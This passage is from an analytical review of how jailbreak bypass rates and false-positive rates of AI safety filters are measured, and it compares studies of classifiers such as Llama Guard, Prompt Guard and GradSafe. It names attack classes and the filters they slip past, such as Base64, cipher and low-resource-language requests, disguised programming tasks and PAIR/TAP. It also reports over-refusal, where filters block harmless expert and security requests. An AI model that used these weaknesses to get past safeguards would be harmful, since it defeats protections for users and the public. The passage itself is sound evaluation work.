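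A company may also want to know how risky the worst of many prompts is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that each prompt draws a harmful output, then extrapolate from the ten highest values in a small test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues used the model's probability of writing a particular harmful text or keyword, instead of judging full answers.

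These forecasts all assume that the attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts in real use. Failed attempts can also make later ones less likely to succeed, because a company that suspends accounts after repeated alerts may stop an attacker long before the thousandth try.

### Which attacks does the rate describe?

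A confidence interval applies only to the population of requests the tester sampled from. If a filter misses 2% of requests about weapons and 20% of requests about fraud, its bypass rate is 3.8% on a test set with nine weapons requests for every fraud request, and 11% on an even mix.

Some test sets also include goals that aren't clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten prompts about political activities and clearly allowed answering two. The other seven were borderline. Correctly letting such questions through would worsen a filter's bypass rate.

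Test prompts may also differ from what users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test sets resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

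Studies also often reuse the same goals. Feng and colleagues took their 159 goals from HarmBench, which was also one of the five sources for the 417 goals Xin and colleagues used. When two such studies agree, it may be partly because they tested some of the same goals.

### Comparing rates from different studies

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, *measurement validity*, requires each test to measure its quantity accurately, which includes using a judge whose errors don't favour one side.

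Their main example of a comparison that fails the first condition comes from Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2024), where a new attack succeeded on 89% of goals and an older one on 31%. The new attack was scored on the best of 392 answers per goal, and the older one on a single answer. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap doesn't show that the new attack is better.

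Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts unaltered to Llama 2 7B 50 times, using settings that made the model's answers highly random. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88% with a similar number of tries, though with a slightly different judge. A new attack that gets many tries should therefore have to beat repeated sending of the unaltered prompt.

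The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one of Feng and colleagues' attacks did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

A fair comparison of bypass rates requires studies to use the same population of goals, the same attacks, and the same number of tries per goal. The studies also need the same denominator, the same rule for counting success, and filters set to similar false-positive rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions are often ambiguous and that the released code often omits the calculation. Readers can rarely correct a mismatch unless the researchers published the result of every attempt.

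## How many harmless requests does the filter block?

A filter that blocks every message has a bypass rate of 0%, so a bypass rate means little without the false-positive rate. One of the filters in Xin and colleagues' study blocks almost every message.

### A filter that flagged everything

PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, let through almost none of the attacks in most of Xin and colleagues' tests. It also flagged practically all of their 417 harmless requests. The paper gives its false-positive rate as 1.00, which after rounding means at least 415 of the 417. The researchers measured this by running each filter on plain requests, with no jailbreak applied:

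| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard gave the same verdict on both kinds of request, so its low pass rates are no evidence that it recognised the attacks.

This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack method tested. Without PromptGuard, that conclusion depends mostly on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers asked to judge whether each text was harmful. Its pass rates were below 10%, but it flagged about 58 of the 417 harmless requests. If o3 is also excluded, one disguised-wording attack got past the best of the other four filters 17% to 29% of the time, depending on the model under attack.

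A company also can't know in advance which filter will catch the next attack, so to benefit from "at least one" it would have to run them all and block a request whenever any of them fired. The combined false-positive rate can't be lower than the highest single rate, so with PromptGuard included it would be about 100%. With only the other five filters, it would be between 14% and 43%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

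PromptGuard's result may be due to the way Xin and colleagues used it. They tested the first version, which gives each text three scores: benign, jailbreak and injection. An injection is an instruction planted in material that the model reads, such as a web page. In the model card for *Prompt-Guard-86M*, Meta advises developers to check users' messages with the jailbreak score alone, and to add the injection score only for third-party material, where instructions are out of place. Xin and colleagues added the jailbreak and injection scores for every prompt and blocked any total above 0.99. A user's request is normally an instruction, so a harmless one could easily get a high injection score. The researchers don't report the two scores separately, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

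Meta reports far lower false-positive rates, 0.4% on data similar to the training data and 3.9% on an unfamiliar set, where the filter caught 97.5% of jailbreaks. PromptGuard's successor, Prompt Guard 2, drops the injection label. The 100% false-positive rate is a good reason to disregard the original filter's pass rates in this study, but it is a poor estimate of the rate when developers follow Meta's advice.

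### Moving the threshold

The table shows how raising the threshold trades blocked harmless requests for missed attacks in two invented filters:

| Threshold | A: attacks missed | A: harmless blocked | B: attacks missed | B: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 5% | 3% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.1% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0% | 30% | 1% |

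If both filters are set to block 5% of harmless requests, A misses 4% of attacks and B misses 10%. At 1%, A misses 10% and B misses 30%. A is the better filter at either setting. If both filters come with a threshold of 0.5, comparing them at that threshold makes B look better, because it misses 6% of attacks and A misses 10%, but B also blocks ten times as many harmless requests as A.

A fair comparison therefore holds the false-positive rate constant. Groq, which hosts models for developers, reports that at a 1% false-positive rate, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 catches 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one catches 88.7%. If both figures come from the same test data, the smaller model misses more than four times as many attacks. OpenAI's classifier and LlamaGuard can also be compared fairly in Xin and colleagues' table, because their false-positive rates differ by only one percentage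 point. LlamaGuard missed 4% of the plain harmful requests and OpenAI's classifier missed 23%.

The 2025 system by Sharma and colleagues has an input filter and an output filter, each with its own threshold. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The whole system could block at most 5% of single-message conversations in WildChat. It could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations and by at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

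Changing the threshold doesn't make a filter better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Better training can, but it may just reduce one type of error while increasing the other. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter whose developers added training data in six rounds and changed the training objective once. These changes repeatedly led the filter either to catch more disguised harmful requests but block more disguised harmless ones, or to block fewer harmless ones but miss more harmful ones. Across all the test sets, it missed 15.6% of harmful examples and flagged 26.8% of harmless ones. Seven of the 19 groups of test sets contained no harmless examples, so they measured only how well the filter detected harmful ones.

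Sharma and colleagues had more success by adding harmless texts to their classifiers' training data. They generated the texts from a written list of permitted subjects, such as school chemistry and the properties of cleaning products. The added texts improved robustness by over 40%. They think this helped the classifiers recognise the harmless requests used to set the thresholds, so the thresholds could be stricter.

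### Which harmless requests?

The false-positive rate depends on the harmless requests in the test at least as much as the bypass rate depends on the attacks. Sharma and colleagues measured one pair of filters, designed to block information about chemical weapons, on four sets:

| Harmless set | Blocked by the filters |
|---|---|
| Conversations on Claude.ai | 0.38%, beyond the model's own refusals |
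| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4%, beyond the model's own refusals |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test of expert-level science | 26.05% |

The highest figure is almost 70 times the lowest. All four accurately describe the same system, and a company could advertise any of them as its false-positive rate.

Filters usually flag harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones more often than ordinary traffic. In *PGuard* (2026), most versions of the filter flagged 14% to 15% of the requests in two sets of this kind, though the best version flagged 6%. On average, the versions flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text requests from real users, and 0.6% or less of requests that combined text and images.

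Some filters seem to react to particular words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injection attacks. IBM's Granite filter flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Llama Guard 3 flagged no prompts with one or two such words and 0.88% of those with three. The counts are small, as 0.88% is one prompt out of about 113.

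A filter that flags nothing in one set of harmless texts can still wrongly flag texts in another. Google's ShieldGemma flagged nothing on NotInject, whose harmless prompts contain trigger words from injection attacks, possibly because it detects harmful subjects and those words don't resemble one. But *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 filters on prompts, reasoning and answers from reasoning models, found that the ShieldGemma filters wrongly flagged harmless texts far more often than they missed harmful ones, which the paper describes as severe over-refusal.

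A false-positive rate of zero can also come from a small sample. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) tests defences for models that must keep a password secret, and reports an interval with each rate. With GPT-4o-mini at one level of defence, it found no false positives among ordinary users' prompts, but the 95% interval runs up to 0.37%. At the other levels, the rate was between 0.1% and 2.4%. Rates were significantly higher for prompts the researchers wrote as difficult borderline cases.

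People can also disagree about whether a request is harmless. Xin and colleagues' list of wrongly flagged requests includes a poem about the Holocaust and a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, which few people would want to block. It also includes instructions for remotely accessing a cash machine and a social-media thread on the most common methods of suicide. Many companies would want a filter to block those two, but doing so would raise its false-positive rate in this study.

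### Refusal rates on live traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several generations of its filters. The prototype that outsiders attacked in the company's first public red-teaming campaign refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so its strong results against attackers came from a system that Anthropic could not have released. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version for the same range of weapons, which refused about 1.74% of traffic. They also built the narrower chemical-weapons filters in the table above.

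The 0.38% for those chemical-weapons filters is the increase in the refusal rate that the researchers found when they compared 5,000 sampled conversations with and without the filters. That is only 19 extra refusals, and the method from the previous section gives a 95% interval of about 0.24% to 0.59%.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the January 2026 system would have blocked 0.05% of queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured this in a *shadow deployment*, in which the filter records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The rate is almost 90% lower than the earlier 0.38% they compare it with, but the two filters cover different weapons, and the figures come from different models and periods. The older study also counted conversations instead of queries. If a filter blocks one query in a single ten-query conversation, the rate is 100% by conversation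 but 10% by query.

In a closer comparison from the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation's design refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system refused about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in them more often.

These figures also show that filters set to the same false-positive rate on one dataset can refuse different amounts of other traffic. The researchers set both the previous-generation design and the first intermediate one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic one refused almost twice as much as the other. The two systems guarded different models, which may explain part of the gap.

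### How many of the blocked requests were harmful?

A refusal rate on live traffic is not a false-positive rate, because some of the blocked requests really were harmful. Let $r$ be the share of all requests that the filter blocks, $h$ the share that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful requests that it catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate. Then

$$r=h\,d+(1-h)\,f\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{r-h\,d}{1-h}$$

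The company knows the refusal rate $r$ but usually not $h$ or $d$, since nobody has labelled the traffic. If harmful requests are rare, the false-positive rate $f$ can't be much higher than $r$.

A service that receives one million requests a day would block 3,800 of them at a refusal rate of 0.38%, and 500 at 0.05%. The next table shows how many of the blocked requests would be harmless at three levels of misuse if the filter catches 90% of harmful requests.

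| Harmful requests per million | Harmful and blocked | Harmless among 3,800 blocked | Harmless among 500 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 3,791 (99.8%) | 491 (98%) |
| 100 | 90 | 3,710 (98%) | 410 (82%) |
| 500 | 450 | 3,350 (88%) | 50 (10%) |

In the middle row, the filter with the 0.05% refusal rate has a false-positive rate of only 0.041%, yet more than four out of five requests it blocks are harmless. This happens because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, here by almost 10,000 to one, as with the inaccurate judge in an earlier section.

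The 0.38% column probably still understates the share of harmless requests. The 0.38% figure excludes requests the model would have refused without the filter, which probably include many of the openly harmful ones.

The last row is close to the maximum for the 0.05% filter. If the filter catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 500 requests per million, there can be at most about 556 harmful requests per million. To find out which row applies, the company would need people to read a random sample of the blocked requests and judge how many were harmful.

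### Who gets blocked

An average over all traffic hides the fact that the false positives fall mostly on people whose work is close to the forbidden subject. In the chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself refused 3.6%, and Sharma and colleagues' filters blocked another 3.4%, so the filters nearly doubled the number of refusals. If each conversation had an independent 3.4% chance of a block, someone who held 20 of them would have about a 50% chance of at least one. At the overall rate of 0.38%, the chance would be about 7%. (Some of these conversations may have been harmful, since the instructions for selecting them asked only whether they concerned chemistry.)

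The filters blocked about one in four GPQA questions but only one in 67 of the easier MMLU questions, which suggests that experts are the most likely to have harmless requests blocked. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's limited understanding of technical chemistry. Larger classifiers that caught the same share of attacks generally blocked fewer GPQA questions, so the problem may lessen as filters improve.

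Filters that refuse the same share of everyday chats can still block scientists' harmless requests at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their text classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

Security work has a similar problem, because a harmless question about an attack shares much of the attack's vocabulary. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests injection detectors on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. It argues that sets like NotInject, whose creators deliberately added the trigger words, may understate how often detectors block realistic requests. A detector can therefore do well on such a set and still block a security researcher's harmless requests.

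The false-positive rate may miss much of the filter's burden on biologists, because Anthropic deliberately blocks professional virology requests and counts those blocks as correct. A virologist would still get no answer to such a request from Claude Fable 5 even if the false-positive rate were zero.

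## Which types of defence are bypassed most often?

In static tests, perplexity checks let through almost every attack written in readable text, while language models that reason about a request before giving a verdict let through relatively few. The ranking of the other defences varies between studies. A static test measures how well a filter handles a fixed set of existing attacks, none of which were designed against that filter.

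### Nine input checks on two models

In a June 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail set-ups on two open models. Llama-3-8B resists most of the attacks without a guardrail, but Vicuna-13B doesn't.

Six of the nine attacks were static, and the other three adjusted to each guardrail during the test. The static attacks were a set of 1,000 jailbreak prompts shared online, two optimised-text attacks, a disguised-wording attack, a set of 315 harmful requests in Bengali and a set of 600 multi-turn attacks. The optimised and disguised attacks covered only 100 goals each, so chance could move their rates by up to ten points. The paper's averages mix all nine attacks, so the table below averages only the static six, weighted equally. It covers guardrails that check the request before the model answers.

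| Guardrail | Type | Attacks passed, Llama-3 | Attacks passed, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Filter | Perplexity check | 94% | 84% |
| Prompt Guard | Small classifier | 57% | 56% |
| Llama Guard | Language model trained as a classifier | 70% | 75% |
| WildGuard | Language model trained as a classifier | 35% | 35% |
| SelfDefend (direct) | Language model with a checking prompt | 42% | 39% |
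| SelfDefend (intent) | Language model with a checking prompt | 33% | 32% |
| GuardReasoner | Language model that reasons first | 24% | 23% |
| GradSafe | Gradient method | 60% | 100% |
| Gradient Cuff | Gradient method | 19% | 43% |

These bypass rates include attacks that got past a guardrail but that the model then refused. With no guardrail, the six attacks got harmful answers from Llama-3 only 10% of the time on average, compared with 55% for Vicuna.

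Wang and colleagues measured false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. The direct version of SelfDefend flagged the most, at 22.1%, and WildGuard flagged more than 10%. Several of the researchers also designed SelfDefend, but it ranked in the middle of their comparison.

### Perplexity checks and small classifiers

The perplexity check flagged no prompts from five of the six static attacks. The sixth attack uses a search program to find an optimised string of gibberish to add to the request. The check was designed for this kind of attack, but it caught 96% of the prompts when the attack targeted Vicuna and only 38% when it targeted Llama-3, so its success depended on which strings the program found.

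Wang and colleagues set a lenient threshold, equal to the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter one in *DecipherGuard*, but it didn't help much. They applied ten fixed attacks to 1,879 harmful requests and ran the resulting 18,790 prompts through several filters. The perplexity filter caught 28.67% of the prompts, the lowest share of any filter in the comparison.

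It also seems to have blocked many harmless requests. Yang and colleagues don't list false-positive rates separately, but they combine the detection rate $d$ and the false-positive rate $f$ into one score:

$$G=\sqrt{d\,(1-f)}\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=1-\frac{G^2}{d}$$

The perplexity check scored 45.83%, which implies that it flagged about 27% of harmless requests. The researchers had aimed for a threshold that would flag about 1%. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate close to zero for Llama Guard.

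Neither study tested a keyword list on its own. The closest example is SmoothLLM, one of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested. It makes several copies of a request, swaps 10% of the characters in each and sends them to the model. It then uses a keyword list to judge whether each answer is a refusal, and goes with the majority. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM cut the average success rate of the five static attacks other than the many-turn one from 61% to 32%.

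On the many-turn attack, the success rate rose from 24% without SmoothLLM to 88% with it, and it rose by a similar amount on Llama-3. Wang and colleagues don't explain this result, which may come from the way they ran the conversations. The increase on Llama-3 is largely why SmoothLLM had the highest average attack success rate of all their guardrails on that model.

Meta's small classifier, Prompt Guard, caught all 1,000 of the shared jailbreak prompts but missed at least 94% of the attacks with disguised wording and every request in Bengali. Meta built it to recognise the form of a jailbreak, which a plain request in Bengali doesn't have.

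Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, found a similar split. They compared their new defence with existing filters on more than 1,400 harmful prompts, with ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo as the protected models. Prompt Guard caught every prompt that used either of two well-known role-play templates, but only about a third of those from PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to write the prompts.

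The two studies report different detection rates for the gibberish attack. Prompt Guard caught 98% of the prompts made against Vicuna-13B in the first study, but 60% of those made against Vicuna-7B and 18% of those made against ChatGLM3 in the second. Both studies used the same published attack, but its search produced different strings for each model.

Chang and colleagues ran Prompt Guard with its default settings. It missed between 41% and 47% of all the jailbreak prompts and flagged 0.6% of their 1,000 harmless requests. In Xin and colleagues' study, it flagged nearly all the harmless requests.

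### Language models as filters

The most accurate text filters in both broad comparisons were language models that generate reasoning before giving a verdict. In Xin and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest pass rates among the filters that did not block everything. In Wang and colleagues' study, GuardReasoner had the lowest static pass rate of any text filter.

Both are expensive to run. According to Xin and colleagues' table, o3 took 7.22 seconds and cost almost one cent per sample, while Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds. (The paper's text gives these times in milliseconds, but seven milliseconds is implausibly fast for a reasoning model.) At one million requests a day, o3 would cost about $9,600 a day. It also flagged more than twice as many harmless requests as Llama Guard.

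The clearest evidence that reasoning helps comes from comparing the two versions of SelfDefend. The direct version asks a language model to find the harmful part of a request, while the intent version asks it to summarise what the user wants before judging. On the disguised-wording attack against Vicuna, the direct version let through 48% of prompts, while the intent version let through 9%. The intent version also flagged fewer harmless requests on OR-Bench, so it didn't catch more attacks simply by being stricter.

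Disguised wording was also the hardest class for most filters in Xin and colleagues' study. On Vicuna-7B, averaging the published pass rates of the five filters other than PromptGuard gives:

| Attack class | Average pass rate, by attack |
|---|---|
| Optimised text (two attacks) | 8% and 21% |
| Prompts written by a second language model (three attacks) | 21% to 23% |
| Disguised wording (three attacks) | 29% to 45% |

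Bypass rates varied widely between the filters in these averages. OpenAI's classifier let through 81% of attacks that hid a request inside a programming task, Llama Guard let through 45%, and o3 let through 0% to the nearest per cent.

### Gradient methods

A gradient shows how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a given reply more likely. GradSafe pairs the user's request with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient for the parameters that matter most for safety. It flags the request if this gradient points in much the same direction as the gradients from known harmful requests. Gradient Cuff instead measures how sharply a slight change to the request alters the model's tendency to refuse.

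In Xin and colleagues' study, GradSafe caught 97% of plain harmful requests but almost none of the prompts from some types of disguised attack. It detected none of the programming-task prompts made to attack Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Vicuna or the two commercial models. The researchers think GradSafe depends too heavily on the request and the reply "Sure" forming a meaningful exchange.

It also detected at most 3% of the prompts from another disguised-wording attack on four of those five models, but 98% of the prompts used on the fifth, Qwen. OpenAI's classifier also caught far more of the Qwen prompts than of the others, so the Qwen prompts were probably less well disguised.

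InjecGuard, a small classifier, has nearly opposite weaknesses. On Vicuna-7B, it caught every programming-task prompt but let through 82% of the prompts from a language model trained to write jailbreaks, of which GradSafe let through 6%. If a company blocked whatever either filter flagged, at most 22% of prompts could pass in seven of the eight attacks with usable results. In the eighth, a disguised-wording attack, up to 66% could still pass. The pair would flag between 12% and 18% of harmless requests. (GradSafe's detection and pass rates for some attacks don't add up to 100%, so these limits use the less favourable figure.)

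GradSafe's results also depend on which model supplies the gradients. Xin and colleagues took them from a Llama 2 model, whichever model they were protecting, and GradSafe detected 78% of one readable optimised-text attack on Vicuna-7B. Wang and colleagues treated GradSafe as part of the protected model, and it detected none of a version of the same attack on Vicuna-13B. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results on Vicuna to its weaker safety training. A gradient method may therefore work worst on the models that most need an external filter.

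Neither study tested a probe, and the gradient results can't stand in for one, because activations and gradients are different numbers.

### Checking the answer as well

Wang and colleagues also ran Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner as exchange classifiers. Over all nine attacks on Llama-3, the attack success rate with GuardReasoner was 13.5% when it read only requests and 14.1% when it read exchanges. These rates are comparable, but the published pass rates, 28.0% for requests and 14.1% for exchanges, are not. They make reading exchanges look much safer than it is, because the pass rate published for exchange classifiers is identical to the attack success rate and so leaves out every attack that passed and drew a harmless answer.

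Whether a filter works better on the input or the output depends on the attack. The next table shows the share of attacks that got a harmful answer from Vicuna despite the filter.

| Filter | Disguised wording, request only | Disguised wording, exchange | Shared jailbreak prompts, request only | Shared jailbreak prompts, exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 65% | 39% | 19% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 33% | 9% | 1% | 7% |
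| GuardReasoner | 15% | 4% | 0% | 5% |

A model that decodes a disguised request often answers in plain words, which an output filter can recognise. A shared jailbreak prompt usually contains a familiar role or set of instructions that an input filter can recognise, and the answer may look milder than the prompt.

Xin and colleagues found that checking the answers also helped with disguised requests. On GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's classifier flagged 1% of the programming-task prompts but 53% of the answers to them. But for TAP, checking the answers added almost nothing.

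Reading the exchange also reduced false positives. WildGuard's rate on OR-Bench fell from over 10% to below 5%. But it added delay, because in this test the filter had to wait for the full answer.

Using the same product to check both prompts and answers may catch few of the jailbreaks that the prompt check misses. Chang and colleagues tested only jailbreaks that had drawn an unsafe answer from ChatGLM3. OpenAI's classifier missed 56.2% of these prompts and flagged 3.1% of the answers to those it missed. Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% of the prompts and flagged 13.7% of the answers to those it missed. AutoDefense, which uses several language models to review the answer together, caught 47.3%, but it checked every answer, including those to easily recognised prompts.

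Two of the study's detection rates for Llama Guard 4 can't both be right. For attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, the study gives a rate of 69.4% from the prompt alone, but 69.1% when a flag on either the prompt or the answer counted. Counting flags on the answer as well can't lower the rate, so at least one figure is wrong, although the error is small.

### Encoded requests and other languages

Yang and colleagues report that Llama Guard's detection rate fell by 24.16% under jailbreak attack and that of OpenAI's classifier by 37.45%. These are percentage points. The relative falls are larger:

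| | Plain requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81.64% | 57.48% | 24.16 | 30% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 76.64% | 39.19% | 37.45 | 49% |

For Llama Guard, the share of prompts missed more than doubled, from 18.36% to 42.52%.

Three of the ten attacks caused about 85% of that fall. Llama Guard caught 2.55% of requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, 4.84% of those in a simple letter-shifting cipher and 32.73% of those in Zulu. Based on the overall average, it caught about 76% of requests under the other seven attacks, only five or six points below its rate on plain requests. On average, fixed jailbreak templates and code-based attacks lowered its detection rate only slightly, although Yang and colleagues also describe it as vulnerable to the templates.

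A newer version of Llama Guard gave the opposite result. In Chang and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 4 caught every Base64 attack, while OpenAI's classifier and Prompt Guard caught none. Llama Guard 4 may be able to read encoded text, or it may simply flag anything encoded, including harmless data that a developer pastes into a chatbot. The harmless requests in the test were ordinary instructions and role-play, so the results fit either explanation.

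An encoded request is dangerous only if the protected model can understand it. Yang and colleagues tested filters with no model behind them, while *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how models respond to such requests. Base64 attacks succeeded 2% of the time on ChatGLM3 and 15% on Vicuna, but 49% on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Requests in Zulu succeeded 4% of the time on ChatGLM3 and 76% on GPT-4. Missing these requests may therefore matter little when a filter protects a weak model, but become a serious problem when the company installs a more capable one.

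Text filters differ widely on Bengali, a language they may have seen little of in training. Llama Guard let through 95% of Wang and colleagues' Bengali requests, WildGuard 80% and GuardReasoner 35%. The version of Llama Guard that reads the exchange hardly reduced harmful answers from Vicuna, with 25.4% of the requests drawing one without a guardrail and 24.8% with it.

The researchers didn't run the same 315 requests in English, so some of the misses may come from the subjects of the requests, and the test can't measure exactly how much the change of language reduced accuracy. The Bengali and Zulu results also don't show how these filters would handle French or Chinese, for which they probably had more training data.

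### Attacks that a filter hasn't seen

*DecipherGuard* also presents a defence that adds two parts to Llama Guard. The first tries to decode Base64 and the letter-shifting cipher, and translates Zulu into English. The second is a small amount of extra training on jailbreak prompts. Decoding alone raised detection on the test prompts from 57.65% to 76.23%, extra training alone raised it to 92.31%, and the two together raised it to 94.05%. The combined score implies a false-positive rate of about 1%.

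Yang and colleagues trained and tested the filter on the same ten attacks, using 940 jailbreak prompts for training and about 15,000 others for testing. Each harmful request appears in ten versions, and the random split seems to have been by prompt rather than by request, so the filter could have trained on one version of a request and been tested on another. The decoder also handles exactly the three disguises used in the test. A better test of generalisation would train the filter on nine attacks and measure how often it detects the tenth, using requests that did not appear in any form during training.

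GuardrailAgent deals with new attacks by collecting examples. It compares each request with stored jailbreak prompts and with summaries of attack methods from research papers, then compares the model's answer with stored harmful answers. When the output check catches an answer whose prompt passed the input check, the system stores that prompt.

With a full store, the system caught 93% to 94% of attacks on each of the three protected models and flagged 1.6% of harmless requests. It had built the store from widely used jailbreak datasets and published research, and the test attacks were also public, so the catch rate mainly measures how well it recognises known methods. Its checks added an average of 6.8 seconds per request and 3.6 seconds per answer.

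Chang and colleagues ran a more revealing test that started with the store empty. The system's input check caught 3.3% of attacks at first and 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It learned to catch template attacks from a few examples but improved much less on PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary more. The first attackers to use a new method would therefore have a good chance of success, and later attackers might too if the method's prompts are more varied.

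Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on nine models and then added eight defences. PAIR and TAP still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight deployed. An optimised-text attack that starts from a human-written template succeeded every time on the undefended DeepSeek-V3, but Prompt Guard alone could reduce its success rate to 0%. Chu and colleagues conclude that the template attacks are easier to stop because their prompts resemble one another.

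The 15% needs some caution because Chouldechova and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy allows some of this study's 160 questions. Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions without a jailbreak. Some of the remaining successes may be answers that a reasonable filter should let through.

Filters trained on jailbreaks also had trouble detecting prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions. Wang and colleagues tested their language-model guardrails on 203 injections. The guardrails still gave verdicts, but their ability to detect the injections was modest at best.

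### Which rankings hold up?

The five studies tested different things, and each leaves a different gap.

| Study | What it tested | Main result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues, December 2025 | Six filters, ten attacks, seven models | o3 missed the fewest attacks among usable filters | How often an attack that passed did harm |
| Wang and colleagues, June 2025 | 13 guardrail set-ups, nine attacks, two models | GuardReasoner was the best text filter | How activation probes compare |
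| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Filters alone, ten attacks | Encodings and Zulu defeated Llama Guard 3 | Detection of attacks absent from training |
| Chu and colleagues, July 2025 | 17 attacks, nine models, eight defences | PAIR and TAP survived all eight defences | Bypass rates, since it measured attack success |
| Chang and colleagues, 2026 | A new defence and four others, ten kinds of attack, three models | The new defence caught the most | How the defences rank when a neutral party tests them |

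Three rankings are fairly consistent across studies. Perplexity checks were bypassed most often, or nearly so, in both studies that report their pass rates. Reasoning models were bypassed least often among the text filters in both broad comparisons. Llama Guard caught more attacks than OpenAI's classifier in all three studies that tested both. Llama Guard's false-positive rate was one percentage point higher than the classifier's in Xin and colleagues' study and about two points lower in Chang and colleagues' study, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain its lead.

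Agreement among the five studies is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated groups, because three of them come from CISPA, a German research centre, and share a co-author. Chang and colleagues also took many of their attacks from *JailbreakRadar*.

Other rankings reverse between studies. Prompt Guard let through fewer static attacks than Llama Guard in Wang and colleagues' study, but more than Llama Guard 4 in Chang and colleagues' study. The first study used an early Llama Guard built on Llama 2, and its many shared jailbreak templates favoured Prompt Guard. These studies use "Llama Guard" for at least three versions. Xin and colleagues link to version 3 but describe the original, so it is unclear which one they used.

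A newer version of a filter can also look worse because it was tested on different questions. For TAP on Vicuna-7B, 10% of attacks passed Llama Guard's checks on prompts and answers in Xin and colleagues' study, while 44% passed Llama Guard 4 in Chang and colleagues' study. OpenAI's classifier also caught a smaller share of attacks in the second study, so the milder questions from *JailbreakRadar* are a more likely explanation than a decline in Llama Guard.

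The studies disagreed most on many-turn attacks. Llama Guard let through only 4% of them on the two commercial models in Xin and colleagues' study, but 97% in Wang and colleagues' study when it read only requests. The studies used different attacks and gave the filters different text. Xin and colleagues say the final conversation remained detectable, after the harmful purpose had become clear, while Wang and colleagues describe their prompts as the initial ones in each attack.

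All the protected models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are also a poor guide to how often a bypass would lead to harm with a current model.

Wang and colleagues ranked the defences by attack success, pass rate, delay, memory use and false positives, rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1 and weighting them equally. Prompt Guard came first, even though more than half of the attacks passed it, because it is fast, uses little memory and rarely flags harmless requests. The request-only version of GuardReasoner came last, despite having the lowest attack success rate. If only attack success and pass rate counted, Prompt Guard would fall to ninth out of 13 and the request-only GuardReasoner would rise to third. A company that screens millions of casual chats might reasonably prefer the first ranking, while one that worries about a single dangerous answer would prefer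 the second.

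## How do the rates change when attackers adapt to the defence?

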